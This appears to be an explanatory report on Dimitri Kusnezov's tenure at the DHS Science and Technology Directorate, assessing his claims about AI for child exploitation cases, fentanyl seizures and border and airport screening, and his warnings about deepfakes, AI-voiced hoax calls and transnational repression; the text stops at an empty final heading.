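# Dimitri Kusnezov on the uses and risks of AI in US homeland security

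## Kusnezov, his office and his argument for preparing for surprise

Dimitri Kusnezov is an American theoretical physicist who headed the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from September 2022 to January 2025. The Directorate researches, develops and tests technology for the department. OpenAI released ChatGPT within three months of his arrival, and much of what he said in public over the next two years was about how AI could help border officers, investigators and emergency managers, and how criminals and hostile states could use it. He usually treated AI as part of the larger problem of how a government department can prepare for events that nobody has forecast.

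### What the office controls

DHS is a federation of agencies, which it calls components. They include Customs and Border Protection, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. The components employ the officers, run the checkpoints and buy most of the equipment. The Directorate is much smaller, with net spending of $911.9 million in fiscal year 2024, about 1% of the department's $89.3 billion, according to USAFacts.

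Congress nevertheless gave the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, who heads the Directorate, a long list of duties. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Under Secretary advises the Secretary of Homeland Security on research priorities, funds and conducts research, tests and evaluates technology, and sets up ways to pass the results to federal, state and local agencies and to companies. The same list, as it appears in FindLaw's *6 U.S.C. § 182*, also includes coordinating all research and testing across the department. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2012 that DHS struggled to oversee research department-wide because so many components were involved.

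So Kusnezov could pay for a prototype scanner, measure how often it failed and tell the Secretary that it was worth having, but a component largely decided whether officers used it. The Directorate also took its priorities directly from the components, Kusnezov told Federal News Network in July 2023. The Coast Guard, for example, would hand over a list of its top worries, and his staff would work out which of them technology could help with and which already had a solution on the market. He was content to leave small improvements to existing products to industry.

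After a doctorate at Princeton, Kusnezov taught theoretical physics at Yale for more than a decade, then in late 2001 joined the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, according to HSToday. He became its chief scientist and ran its supercomputing programme. From early 2019 he was the Energy Department's deputy under secretary for AI and technology. His work there included creating a new AI office, according to the biography in NTSA's *HON Dimitri Kusnezov, Ph.D*. At DHS he also co-chaired the department's AI Task Force. In December 2022 he told students in Omaha that he could happily have stayed in academic life, but that next to the world's problems "physics was small", according to NCITE (2022), a counterterrorism research centre that DHS funds. After DHS he became a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on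 nuclear and biological dangers. NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD* now lists him as former staff.

### Surge and the nonlinear world

Kusnezov gave a full spoken version of his argument in Redefining CyberSecurity's *CES 2024 Coverage*, a podcast that followed the January 2024 consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas and is available in a machine-made transcript. He started with how DHS handles a crisis. When hurricanes, fires and floods come, or when holiday crowds fill the airports, the department "surges", moving staff to where demand is. Kusnezov called this "the only instrument we have". That is a fair description of the first response, but an overstatement for the department as a whole, which also stockpiles supplies and pays for preparation in advance.

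Kusnezov thought DHS could handle a run of disasters by surging people to them, provided that things then calmed down and everyone went home. His example was a fire in Maui, a flood in Southern California and then a hurricane in Florida, all in a short time. The sequence fits August 2023, when fire destroyed much of Lahaina, Tropical Storm Hilary soaked California and Hurricane Idalia hit Florida within about three weeks. If things do calm down, the department's risk models stay roughly right, and vendors need only improve their products by a few per cent a year.

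He doubted that the calm would keep returning, for two reasons. One is the weather. Events that forecasters used to describe as once in 500 years now happen often enough that people are used to them. The Arctic is also changing, though more slowly. By his figure, Alaska is warming four times faster than the rest of the country, and a visitor to Point Barrow can look out and see no ice on the horizon. As sea routes between Asia and Europe open, ships will use them, and the Coast Guard will have to do search and rescue in waters where it has had little reason to be.

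The other reason is technology, where he emphasised combination more than speed. He said machine learning, gene editing, nanomaterials, 3D printing and autonomous machines have all become engineering platforms that people can snap together "like Lego blocks" into something new. Because of cheap tools and global connections, the people doing this need not be experts or friendly to the United States. He had earlier made the same point to a defence electronics magazine, in AFCEA's *On Point*, where he spoke of "low-cost, disruptive surprises".

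Kusnezov calls this a "nonlinear" world, meaning that nobody can project its future from past experience. He knows the mathematical meaning of the word well but uses it loosely here. In mathematics, a system is nonlinear when its output is not proportional to its input, and such a system can still be perfectly predictable. In the podcast, he said this world raises two questions for DHS: whether there are "force multipliers", a military term for anything that lets the same number of people do more, and what new harms the department should expect from inventions it has not seen yet.

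The argument combines two separate problems, heavier workloads and unprecedented events. More hurricanes, closer together, would add to the workload, but they need not be a surprise, and a department that expects them could simply hire more people. Force multipliers are also a good answer here, because software that sorts damage reports or schedules crews helps existing DHS staff do more. It is much less clear that AI helps with an attack or accident of a kind that no one has seen, because a machine-learning system learns from records of the past. In an April 2023 keynote, reported in GovCon Wire's *DHS' Dimitri Kusnezov Shares Vision for AI, Quantum & Other Tech Developments*, Kusnezov wondered whether very large collections of data might reveal "patterns of risk" at airports and ports of entry that would otherwise stay hidden. They might, but if the future does not resemble the past, patterns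 in old data are what an agency should trust least, and he did not address this difficulty in the podcast.

The work that followed on force multipliers in disasters was at an early stage when he left. The Directorate held a workshop on extreme weather with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NASA and the National Weather Service in February 2024. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Preparing for Extreme Weather Events* (2024) describes the workshop as a way to better understand the available data and trends. In 2023 the Directorate had also started a programme called Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Domestic Preparedness (2024), a journal for emergency managers, listed the programme's first tasks as assessing the research on emergency management and on AI, and finding out what capabilities emergency managers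 need. These are sensible first steps, but they are a long way from a tool that lets a FEMA team do the work of two.

### AI as glue, and a technology without a theory

Kusnezov said in the podcast that he had chosen to talk about AI, out of everything at the fair, because it is the "glue" that brings the other emerging technologies together. He meant that AI helps very different technologies work with each other and also advances them. Drones and other autonomous machines improve as AI does, and companies everywhere were hiring all the AI researchers they could find.

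His best illustration was the tractor maker John Deere, which he said is now a data company. Its machines map the soil, record where crops do well, sow more seed in those places, and spray weedkiller only on the weeds, which by his recollection saves 60 to 80 per cent of the chemical. AI joins the sensors, records and machinery so that one acts on what another has measured. The value comes from this joining, as no single part is startling. The example fits farm equipment and drones well, but it is vaguer for gene editing or new materials, where he named possible combinations without describing how AI would bring them about.

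Kusnezov also distinguished science from technology. He told Federal News Network that science is "about decisions", closing gaps in knowledge and showing what to worry about, while technology is "about actions", solving problems for people who have to act. Either can advance before the other, and in the April 2023 keynote he used quantum computing and AI as opposite examples. Quantum computing uses the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale to do certain calculations. Physicists understand the theory behind it deeply, but fully working machines did not yet exist. AI has working machines but, in his account, no underlying theory.

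That is a little too strong, because a mathematics of learning has existed for decades. But nobody has a theory that predicts from a large model's design what it will be able to do or where it will go wrong. An engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail before anyone builds it, whereas the only way to find out how a large AI model will behave is to try it on the people and in the conditions it will meet in use. If Kusnezov is right about the missing theory, then testing and evaluation, one of his statutory duties, matters more for AI than for almost anything else the Directorate handled.

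### The Preparedness Series

The Directorate set out this argument in four papers called the Preparedness Series. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported the series' release in December 2023, along with a column in which Kusnezov wrote that the aim was "less surprise and longer lead times" and that the series would set the tone for the Directorate's future research investments. An NTSA handout for one of his later speeches lists the four papers and describes the changes they cover as "bookended" by extreme weather and emerging technology, the same pair as in the podcast.

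*Preparedness in Times of Rapid Change* covers the general theme. Two of the others are about AI. *Foundation Models at the Department of Homeland Security* deals with models that developers train on a broad range of general data and then use as the base for many specialised applications. This is roughly the definition in *Partner AI Publications*, a list from CISA, the DHS agency for civilian cybersecurity. Such models would appeal to anyone who shares Kusnezov's outlook, because a department that cannot predict its next problem might prefer one adaptable model to a dozen narrow ones. Broad training may also reduce the problem of stale data, though it does not remove it.

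The other AI paper is a study of risks from "adversarial AI", a term Kusnezov uses more broadly than its technical sense. Technically, an adversarial attack is one that makes an AI system malfunction, which is how NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term in its guidelines. Kusnezov meant this kind of attack when he told Federal News Network that an attacker can subvert an AI system without touching it. Ordinary hacking, he said, means getting code into a machine, but someone can fool an image-recognition system by changing what the camera sees. In the April 2023 keynote, he also counted deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video that pass as real, as part of "the adversarial side of AI". With deepfakes, the AI system works as its user wants and the victim is a person, so the defences have little in common with those against attacks that make AI malfunction.

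The fourth paper, the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *S&T/Harvard Climate Workshop* (2023), came out of a May 2023 meeting on Alaska and the American Arctic. Kusnezov signed its executive summary with the environmental scientist John Holdren and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not state official DHS policy. Participants described damage to already sparse roads and buildings, whole communities that will have to move, and gaps in communications and weather monitoring as the ice retreats. The proposed remedies include innovation and technology transfer, but most involve talking to communities, strengthening supply chains, drawing on Indigenous knowledge, writing better regulations and finding money. AI does not come up in the summary, and much of the proposed work is outside a technology office's reach.

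### What to fund

Kusnezov argues that because the future is uncertain, DHS should keep its options open and be ready to change course. That is a reason to avoid long commitments to a single product and to hire people who can learn new fields, but it is not by itself a reason to fund any particular thing. Kusnezov counted dozens of fast-moving technologies, and an office with 1% of the department's money cannot invest in all of them.

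Kusnezov replied in the podcast that anyone preparing for a different future is "usually wrong", and that when a bet fails they should change direction without treating the change as a failure. This seems right for research. A laboratory whose projects never fail is probably not trying anything hard, and officials who expect punishment for changing their minds will keep funding projects they no longer believe in. But this attitude offers no way to tell bad luck from bad judgment, because an official can call it a change of direction whether they dropped a project because circumstances changed or because it was a poor idea. Deciding in advance what result would end a project would help to separate the two, but Kusnezov did not propose this in the podcast. Congress wanted something similar for one part of his job. The statute calls for annual measurable objectives and specific targets in the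 civilian effort against chemical, biological and other emerging terrorist threats.

In practice, the components' lists determined much of the near-term work. Markets determined a good deal of the rest, because DHS is what Kusnezov called a "boutique" customer, whose orders for airport scanners or radios for Coast Guard cutters are too small to sustain an industry. The Directorate therefore looked for technology that could be commercially viable without its orders. His example of this working well was CT scanners, which began in hospitals and are now also used to search for explosives. For needs that no market shares, he wanted to discuss companies' five-year plans with them and perhaps pay part of the one-off engineering cost of a new product. He cared most about the work on problems "beyond the horizon", where the Directorate had the most freedom and the least guidance.

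Kusnezov told Federal News Network in July 2023 that he was "not a fan of strategic plans", because it made no sense to fix an end point in a world he could not predict. Ten months later DHS published its first department-wide strategic plan for research, covering seven years, and he praised it as a "visionary roadmap". The two statements conflict less than they seem to. According to Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases innovation, research, and development strategic plan*, which carries the department's announcement, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had ordered the work in 2022, and the plan lists areas of research instead of finished products. The eight areas are sensing, AI and autonomous systems, biotechnology, climate change, communications, cybersecurity, data analysis and modelling, and digital identity. They include both of Kusnezov's bookends, as well as adversarial AI. The announcement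 did not rank the areas, which together cover most of what a homeland security laboratory could conceivably study. DHS left the harder choices to a separate investment roadmap for each area, which it meant to use in its budgets from fiscal year 2027, after Kusnezov had left.

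## Uses: child exploitation cases, drug smuggling and airport screening

By the summer of 2024, Kusnezov was citing results as well as plans for AI at DHS. In an interview for AFCEA's *Leveraging AI To Keep Pace With Nonlinear Change*, he said AI was getting leads to investigators of child sexual exploitation 50 times faster and had increased seizures of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most US overdose deaths, by 50% in a few months. These are among his few public statements that are specific enough to check.

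### Child exploitation cases

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), does most of this work. Its agents often start with photographs and videos that carry no name, date or place, and have to work out who the child is and whether the abuse is still going on. Kusnezov said they must sift through millions of images of children of different ages. The work is slow and hard on the people who do it. "People have to ingest things that are horrible," he said, and he wanted software to do as much of the viewing as possible.

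He mentioned two techniques without describing how they work. One is feature extraction, in which a neural network turns a face, a wallpaper pattern or a school badge into a list of numbers, with similar lists for things that look alike. Software can then compare the lists across millions of files, which no team of analysts could do by eye. If the same bedroom appears in two files that police seized years apart, investigators may learn that the two cases are one, and may be able to identify the town for both from a shop sign visible in one file.

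The other technique is ageing or de-ageing a face. A child in a ten-year-old photograph no longer looks the same, so software estimates how the face would look at another age, and investigators compare the estimate with other pictures. Because the estimate is based on how other people's faces have changed, it can suggest where to look but can't establish who someone is.

HSI and British authorities also ran face recognition tools from Clearview AI and other companies on abuse material that included 4.3 million files, according to a Forbes report summarised by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. This let them identify hundreds of victims and abusers years after the crimes.

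Kusnezov claimed a "50 times improvement" over the past year. He also said that work that used to take three years and a great deal of labour now takes days. The two claims are roughly consistent, since three years divided by 50 is about 22 days, but they may be the same estimate stated in two ways, so their agreement does little to confirm either. A lead also only points to a possible name, place or online account. Faster sorting does not shorten the time an agent needs to get a warrant, find the child and build a case.

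The best-known test of these methods is Operation Renewed Hope, a three-week effort that began on 17 July 2023. More than a dozen law enforcement agencies from several countries reviewed material from old and unsolved cases, some of it decades old and much of it from the dark web, according to Click2Houston's *311 child victims of sexual exploitation identified in ‘cold cases’* (2023). DHS's chief information officer, Eric Hysen, told Congress that September that the operation had identified 311 previously unknown victims, and that AI had enhanced older images and given investigators new leads (*How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2023).

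ICE's *News Releases and Statements* describes the same 311 more carefully, as "probable identifications", including 14 positive contacts and several confirmed rescues. So when the operation ended, most of the 311 were strong leads that someone still had to confirm. Later rounds show how long that can take. ICE reported that the second, in early 2024, positively identified 19 victims, eight of whom investigators rescued from active abuse. According to ICE (2025), the third, in 2025, had produced 36 positive identifications and more than 380 leads when it closed. ICE (2025) announced that agents had identified more than 150 additional children by June of that year.

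This is decent evidence that leads help identify children, and therefore that producing leads faster is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, because nobody ran the operation without the software for comparison, and experts from a dozen agencies working on cold cases for three weeks would probably have identified some children anyway.

HSI identified or assisted 1,170 victims of child exploitation in fiscal year 2022, according to HSToday, 1,806 in 2023, according to ICE's annual report, and 1,783 in 2024 (ICE, 2024). Fiscal 2024 covers most of the year Kusnezov was talking about, so a 50-fold speed-up in leads coincided with a slight fall in victims helped. His claim could still be true, because cases run across years and the software may have helped agents keep up with a growing amount of material, but the totals suggest that finding leads was no longer the main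 limit. In fiscal 2025, when HSI moved agents to immigration work, it identified or rescued roughly 300 fewer victims, according to figures seen by The New York Times and reported by The Independent.

AI-generated images have since slowed the triage that Kusnezov's tools were meant to speed up. Fortune (2026) reported that investigators now have to decide whether each new image shows a child in danger or is AI-generated.

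### Fentanyl seizures

Kusnezov said the 50% rise in fentanyl seizures came "because of the tools we have embedded in the flows of data". He meant data from mobile phones, warrants and other law enforcement actions, which can leave agents with tens of terabytes to go through. Hysen had described one such tool to Congress, the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment, which HSI's innovation lab built. It looks for criminal patterns in data that agents have extracted from phones under court order, and in other records. For instance, a number found in several couriers' phones might belong to the person who hired them.

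This is a plausible way to find more drugs. However, the AFCEA article reports that DHS's public list of AI uses listed ICE's mobile device analytics as still in development and acquisition. HSI may have been using other tools, or an early version of this one, but it would be surprising if a system at that stage caused a 50% jump.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which makes most of the department's fentanyl seizures, publishes running totals that give a rough idea of the months in question. Seizures rose 70% from April to May 2024, and the total for the fiscal year reached over 13,700 pounds, according to a CBP update carried by KXO Radio (2024). By the end of June the total was a little over 15,000 pounds (The Star News Network, 2024). CBP therefore seized only about 1,300 pounds in June, compared with an average of about 1,700 pounds a month over the previous eight months. By the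 end of August the total was over 19,600 pounds, according to a later update (KXO Radio, 2024), which works out to about 2,300 pounds a month for July and August.

These figures can be used to show a 50% rise as easily as a steep fall, and a single seizure can make much of the difference. On 1 August 2024, CBP announced its largest fentanyl seizure ever in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Media Releases Update* (2024). Officers had seized more than 1,000 pounds of pills at the Lukeville crossing in Arizona, which is more than half the amount seized in an average month.

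CBP's fentanyl seizures fell by 21% over the whole fiscal year, from 26,718 pounds to 21,148, even as the agency deployed more scanners, according to *Five Migration and Security Trends at the U.S.-Mexico Border* (Isacson, 2024). Isacson cautiously suggests that the fall may have had more to do with a reported Sinaloa Cartel ban on production in its home state. HSI's figures are more relevant to Kusnezov's claim because its agents work with the phone data. Seizures led by HSI also fell, from 11,300 pounds to 8,500, according to *Illicit Fentanyl* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. Kusnezov may have been right about particular months or a particular office, but the rise did not last the full year.

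Even a lasting rise in seizures would not have shown that the tools worked, because the amount seized depends on both how much traffickers send and what share of it officers catch. A good tool raises that share, but nobody knows how much traffickers send. If they halved their shipments while a new tool increased the share caught by half, seizures would fall by a quarter even though the tool had helped. DHS officials told GAO that more seizures could mean better enforcement or simply more fentanyl.

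Weight is also a poor measure of how much harm officers have prevented, because smugglers have been moving from pills to powder. CBP estimates that a kilogram of powder makes about 75,000 tablets, according to Columbia Gorge News. The Lukeville load had fewer than 9,000 pills per kilogram. A smuggler who switches to powder can therefore carry the same number of doses at about an eighth of the weight.

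CBP also ran ten special operations against fentanyl between fiscal 2021 and 2024, each bringing extra staff and equipment to parts of the border, and its officials credited these with the higher seizures of the later years. GAO counted which methods had contributed to seizures at ports of entry over the four years. Dogs contributed to finding at least 46,800 pounds of fentanyl, scanning equipment to 20,400, and "targeting", the use of intelligence to choose whom and what to inspect, to 11,300. These amounts can overlap because more than one method can contribute to the same seizure, but they suggest that data analysis played a smaller part than dogs or scanning equipment.

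In a law for fiscal year 2023, Congress required DHS to set up a programme to measure how well its technologies and strategies against fentanyl were working. GAO found in 2025 that DHS had not done so. DHS could have started by introducing a tool at some offices before others and comparing them. Without a comparison of this kind, Kusnezov had no good basis for claiming cause and effect.

Fentanyl seizure figures have since become harder to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *Why far less fentanyl is being seized at the border* reports that CBP seized about 12,000 pounds in 2025, down from nearly 22,000 the year before, and that the White House presented the drop as a victory over the drug, although in 2024 a rise was supposed to show success. Seizures also continue to vary widely from month to month. USAFacts' *How much fentanyl is seized at US borders each month?* reports a 42% rise from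 May to June 2026.

### The vehicle model at San Ysidro

Hysen's testimony describes a better documented case of AI finding drugs. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day enter the United States through San Ysidro, in San Diego. Unlike air passengers, their occupants generally send no information ahead, and the officer at the booth has less than a minute to decide whether to wave a car through. CBP's machine-learning model checks the vehicle's crossing history. In the case Hysen described, it found a suspicious pattern in less than 1.4 seconds and alerted the officer, who sent the car for closer inspection. Officers found over 75 kilograms of narcotics in the rear panels and the gas tank.

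Hysen said that alerts from models of this kind had led to 240 seizures so far that year. This is stronger evidence than a national total because each seizure started with an alert. But Hysen did not say how many alerts led to nothing or how many cars carrying drugs the models missed.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of innocent vehicles. With 40,000 vehicles a day, that is about 400 false alerts. Suppose too that 20 of those vehicles carry drugs and the model flags half of them. Officers would then get about 410 alerts a day, of which ten, or one in 41, would be right. Almost any system that looks for something this rare will mostly flag innocent people. The model could still be very useful, since an officer who picked vehicles at random would find drugs in only one of every 2,000.

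The real false-alert rate could be far below 1%, and CBP can lower it by making the model flag only the most suspicious patterns, but the model would then miss more smugglers. The 240 seizures by mid-September average fewer than one a day. If the rate were 1% and all 240 seizures had happened at San Ysidro, the model would have flagged more than 400 innocent vehicles for each seizure. The errors would also affect some drivers more than others. For example, a nurse who works odd shifts on one side of the border and lives on the other might have an unusual crossing pattern every week.

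Hysen said CBP also planned to have AI do the first review of X-ray and similar scans of cargo and vehicles at the crossings, so that officers could concentrate on the riskier ones. That depends on scanning the vehicles, and in January 2026 GAO was still telling Congress in testimony that CBP needed to improve its scanning at land crossings (Benedict, 2026, *Border Security*).

### Five million images a day

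Kusnezov was more tentative about airports. In his April 2023 keynote, he said TSA takes five million images a day and asked whether foundation models were "going to be impactful" there, as reported in Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm*. This relates to his broader question about hidden patterns of risk, which GovCon Wire reported from the same keynote.

The question was reasonable in the spring after ChatGPT appeared, but it does not address what the images show. An X-ray of a bag shows objects, and a model trained on a billion ordinary suitcases might become good at detecting an odd one. A photograph of a face shows who someone is but not what they intend, so a model that looked for "risk" in faces would probably pick up age, ethnicity or nervousness instead. Both kinds of model would also have very few real attacks to learn from, however many images TSA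 took.

The systems Hysen described five months later had the much narrower task of confirming that passengers were who they claimed to be, which requires no theory of what a dangerous passenger looks like. At Detroit and Atlanta, passengers who signed up for TSA's Touchless PreCheck could drop a bag, pass the checkpoint and board using only a live photograph, which the system compared with images they had already given the government, such as a passport photo. In seven states, travellers could also use a digital driving licence, which TSA checked against their face. TSA was still evaluating software to spot threats in baggage scans.

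A newer TSA screening tool, "Answer Engine", went live on 11 June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS classifies it as "high-impact", a category for AI whose output can be a main basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety.

Kusnezov did not think more of this would be enough. He told AFCEA that the answer was not "simply adding an AI platform to the backend" of what DHS already had. "We use it where we can," he said. "It's not a panacea." In the same interview, he said there was no way to do the child exploitation work without AI. The two remarks are compatible because AI can be indispensable for sorting millions of files but of little help in deciding which travellers to distrust.

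### Objections and the department's answer

Civil-liberties groups mostly object to the second kind of use. They are less concerned with the software's errors than with how DHS decides which systems need safeguards. DHS first classified 33% of its AI uses in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, then reduced the share to 20% after downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. One of the department's reasons for such decisions is that a human reviews the output, and Just Security objects to this reasoning. The output may still be used in an investigation or a prosecution, and people tend to defer to automated results.

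DHS responds by pointing to that human review and to its policies. Hysen told Congress that the department brought in its privacy and civil-rights officers from the start, that it tested face matching for bias, and that airport passengers could opt out. When DHS published its 2024 inventory of AI uses, he wrote that the department was exceeding government-wide standards on transparency and responsible use (DHS, 2024). CBP uses one tool, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, to look for security threats and grounds for refusing entry. DHS states in its listing for the tool that the output is not the "sole basis" for any action.

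That assurance is weaker than it seems, because an output can be the main reason for a decision without being the only one. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal agencies, has a stricter test, based on whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision. DHS applied that test to the social media tool, which it classes as high-impact. The San Ysidro search is harder to judge. The officer made the final decision, but Hysen said that, in the past, the officer would have had no cause to look more closely at the car with the drugs in it, so on his account the alert was the reason for the search. Hysen also did not mention any way for drivers to opt out of having their crossings analyzed by a model.

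Stopping 75 kilograms of narcotics may still justify the short delays the vehicle model causes for some innocent drivers. But the public cannot judge this without knowing how many innocent drivers are delayed and how often the same people are delayed.

### What DHS says it uses now

The inventory is the main public record of what DHS does with AI, and it has grown quickly. Hysen counted 41 uses in September 2023, and AFCEA counted 58 in the summer of 2024. The 2025 edition, published in January 2026, listed 238, including 86 for law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). CBP reported 49 of the law enforcement uses and ICE reported 29. DHS classed 35 of the 86 as high-impact.

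Nextgov/FCW describes all 238 uses as "being deployed", but elsewhere in the same article it puts the systems at various levels of deployment. The second description is safer because the inventory lists each use as pre-deployment, deployed or inactive (DHS, 2025), and some of the 238 are not in operation. Part of the growth comes from better reporting. The department's inspector general found in February 2025 that DHS had at first left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition. A use can be anything from a chatbot to a network of surveillance towers, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI affects the people DHS deals with.

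DHS revised the inventory in July 2026, months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop found more than 50 high-impact uses, most of which now had information on how DHS manages their risks. But CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had previously entered. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status with looser requirements. DHS listed an appeals process as "not applicable" for TSA's Answer Engine, although a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that the tool could leave someone detained or unable to travel.

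ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Other tools were in use long before the inventory listed them as deployed. ICE had been using AI translation, including in immigration interviews, since June 2025, but the inventory listed it as not yet deployed until the July 2026 revision.

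## Threats: deepfakes, automated emergency calls and attacks on infrastructure

Kusnezov gave his most concrete account of hostile uses of AI in October 2023, at a Dell forum in Washington. "I worry a lot about the adversarial side of AI," he said, calling it "beyond a cyber problem", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He spoke of immigration officers who cannot tell whether the person they are interviewing is real, automated voices that report false emergencies, and foreign governments that pursue people inside the United States. In his April 2023 keynote, he had also warned of a danger to power and water systems. These were mostly warnings about what could go wrong, and they can be roughly checked against later events.

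### Deepfaked applicants

Kusnezov worried that officers at Citizenship and Immigration Services might interview a deepfake without knowing it. The agency, part of DHS, decides applications for asylum, green cards and citizenship. Kusnezov had touched on this in April, when GovCon Wire quoted him on "deepfakes and that whole trajectory of credentialing", meaning how people prove who they are.

This kind of impersonation needs a video link. Software tracks the impostor's face, draws another face over it many times a second with the same expressions and mouth movements, and passes the result to the meeting program as if it came from the webcam. A second program can change the voice. The new face may belong to a real person whose documents the impostor holds, or it may be invented. The impersonation is much harder to keep up if the impostor has to appear in person at some stage, and the agency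 takes many applicants' fingerprints at its own offices, so the weak points are the steps that need only a camera.

Biometric Update's *DHS and TSA adjust digital strategies with biometrics, facial recognition* describes a DHS research plan that Kusnezov introduced in 2024, with a foreword warning that innovations such as AI "empower our adversaries". The plan includes work on detecting altered passport photographs, such as morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported that the department has since extended its trials of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents.

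In the cases that reporters documented in 2025 and 2026, however, the impostors usually posed as immigration officials or lawyers. *Immigration Scams Surged as Trump’s Sweeps Lured Desperate People to Eager Defrauders* (Roy, D'Annunzio and McSwane, 2026) describes the case of Jasmir Urbina, an asylum seeker from Nicaragua who paid nearly $10,000 to a legal adviser she had found online. The adviser arranged a five-minute virtual hearing, where she told a man in a green uniform with a government insignia that she had a "credible fear" of going home. The law firm was fake, and the United States later deported her. This kind of fraud needs only a uniform and a video link, not a deepfake. AI plays a clearer part in a case from *TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026), in which a scam account posted an AI-generated video of a real immigration lawyer, Mohammad Saleem, asking clients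 to write to a WhatsApp number unconnected to him.

Roy and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission received about 960 complaints of immigration scams a year from 2021 until the 2024 election, and nearly 2,000 in 2025. The rise coincided with the Trump administration's immigration sweeps, which gave fraudsters many more frightened people to approach, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

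Kusnezov's version may also be happening. An agency fooled by an impostor does not know to report it, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### False emergency calls

The FBI defines swatting as making hoax reports of an immediate threat to life, such as a bomb or a shooting, to draw a large police response to an unsuspecting victim. Kusnezov imagined an automated voice that claims to be hiding from a gunman in an elementary school and answers the dispatcher's questions in real time. He said calls like this could inundate 911 centres.

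Automating a hoax emergency call is difficult because the caller has to answer questions live. A dispatcher's questions test the caller, and a recording can't answer when asked which floor the gunman is on. To pass, software has to turn the dispatcher's speech into text, have a language model write a reply in character, and read the reply aloud quickly enough that the pause sounds natural. Consumer voice assistants now do all of this. Software can also make many calls at once, which one person with a telephone cannot.

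People have used synthetic voices to make hoax 911 calls. An early case was Torswats, a Telegram account that sold swatting calls and posted recordings of them. Motherboard listened to dozens of these recordings and matched several to hoaxes reported in local news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* says that the targets included high schools and private homes, and that some calls led to lockdowns or armed police responses. Nobody identified the voice generator, so it may have been a simple text-to-speech program.

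In June 2026, seven Vermont schools received bomb threats read from the same script by a garbled AI-generated voice, VTDigger (2026) reported. Schools in four towns sent their students home. In *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, Diaz (2026) reported that by November, swatters were increasingly using synthetic voices and sound effects to make their calls believable.

A garbled voice reading a script is much less sophisticated than the conversation Kusnezov described, but it still emptied the schools because officials can't safely assume that a bomb threat is false. Hoaxers have done a good deal of damage without live answers. Such answers would make a hoax more convincing, and they would matter most for a reported shooting, where the dispatcher keeps the caller on the line.

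Kusnezov also said "you can't track these" calls because they come over the internet. That is too strong, since internet calls leave records with the companies that carry them, and the FBI works with state and local police to investigate swatting. But tracing a caller who goes through several services in different countries may take months, while armed officers reach the school in minutes.

### Repression in a chosen dialect

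Transnational repression is a government's effort to silence its critics abroad. The government may threaten exiles directly or threaten their relatives at home. ECNL (2026), a European nonprofit that works on civil-society law, calls the second tactic "coercion-by-proxy". The practice of transnational repression is much older than AI, but Kusnezov said in a 2024 interview with AFCEA that foreign states "can be far more selective" about whom they target in the United States because they can now use whatever dialects they choose.

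Dialect suggests who is writing. A threat in the dialect of an exile's home town seems to come from someone who knows the family, whereas one in standard Arabic could come from any official. Writing in dialect can also help an infiltrator pass as a neighbour in a private chat group. A security service used to need a native speaker for each community it wanted to reach, but a language model can now do some of that writing. Models tend to be worse at dialects that people seldom write down, so they help less with those.

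Researchers think the wider problem is growing. ECNL found that AI has made these practices more sophisticated and more severe, and Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, argue that states are increasingly automating them. Deibert (2026), in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, gave a similar warning to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying on activists and journalists. But ECNL's list of tools also includes face recognition, camera networks, deepfakes and disinformation, so language is at most one part of the change. Kusnezov's remark is reasonable as a claim about what has become possible, but he gave no example of a state using AI-written dialect against people in the United States, so it doesn't show that states are doing this.

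In its threat assessment for 2025, DHS expected China and Russia to use generative AI to improve the "scale and scope" of their influence activities aimed at US audiences, according to MeriTalk. Unlike influence campaigns, which are meant to sway the public, repression is meant to frighten particular people, who may need police protection more than a correction of the facts.

The AFCEA article also reports that AI-enabled disinformation helped traffickers make millions of dollars by encouraging migrants to cross the Darién Gap, the roadless jungle between Colombia and Panama. This example is the journalist's and not Kusnezov's, and the article gives no source for it. It is also a different kind of problem, since the traffickers were criminals selling a journey to people who had not yet reached the United States.

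### Power and water

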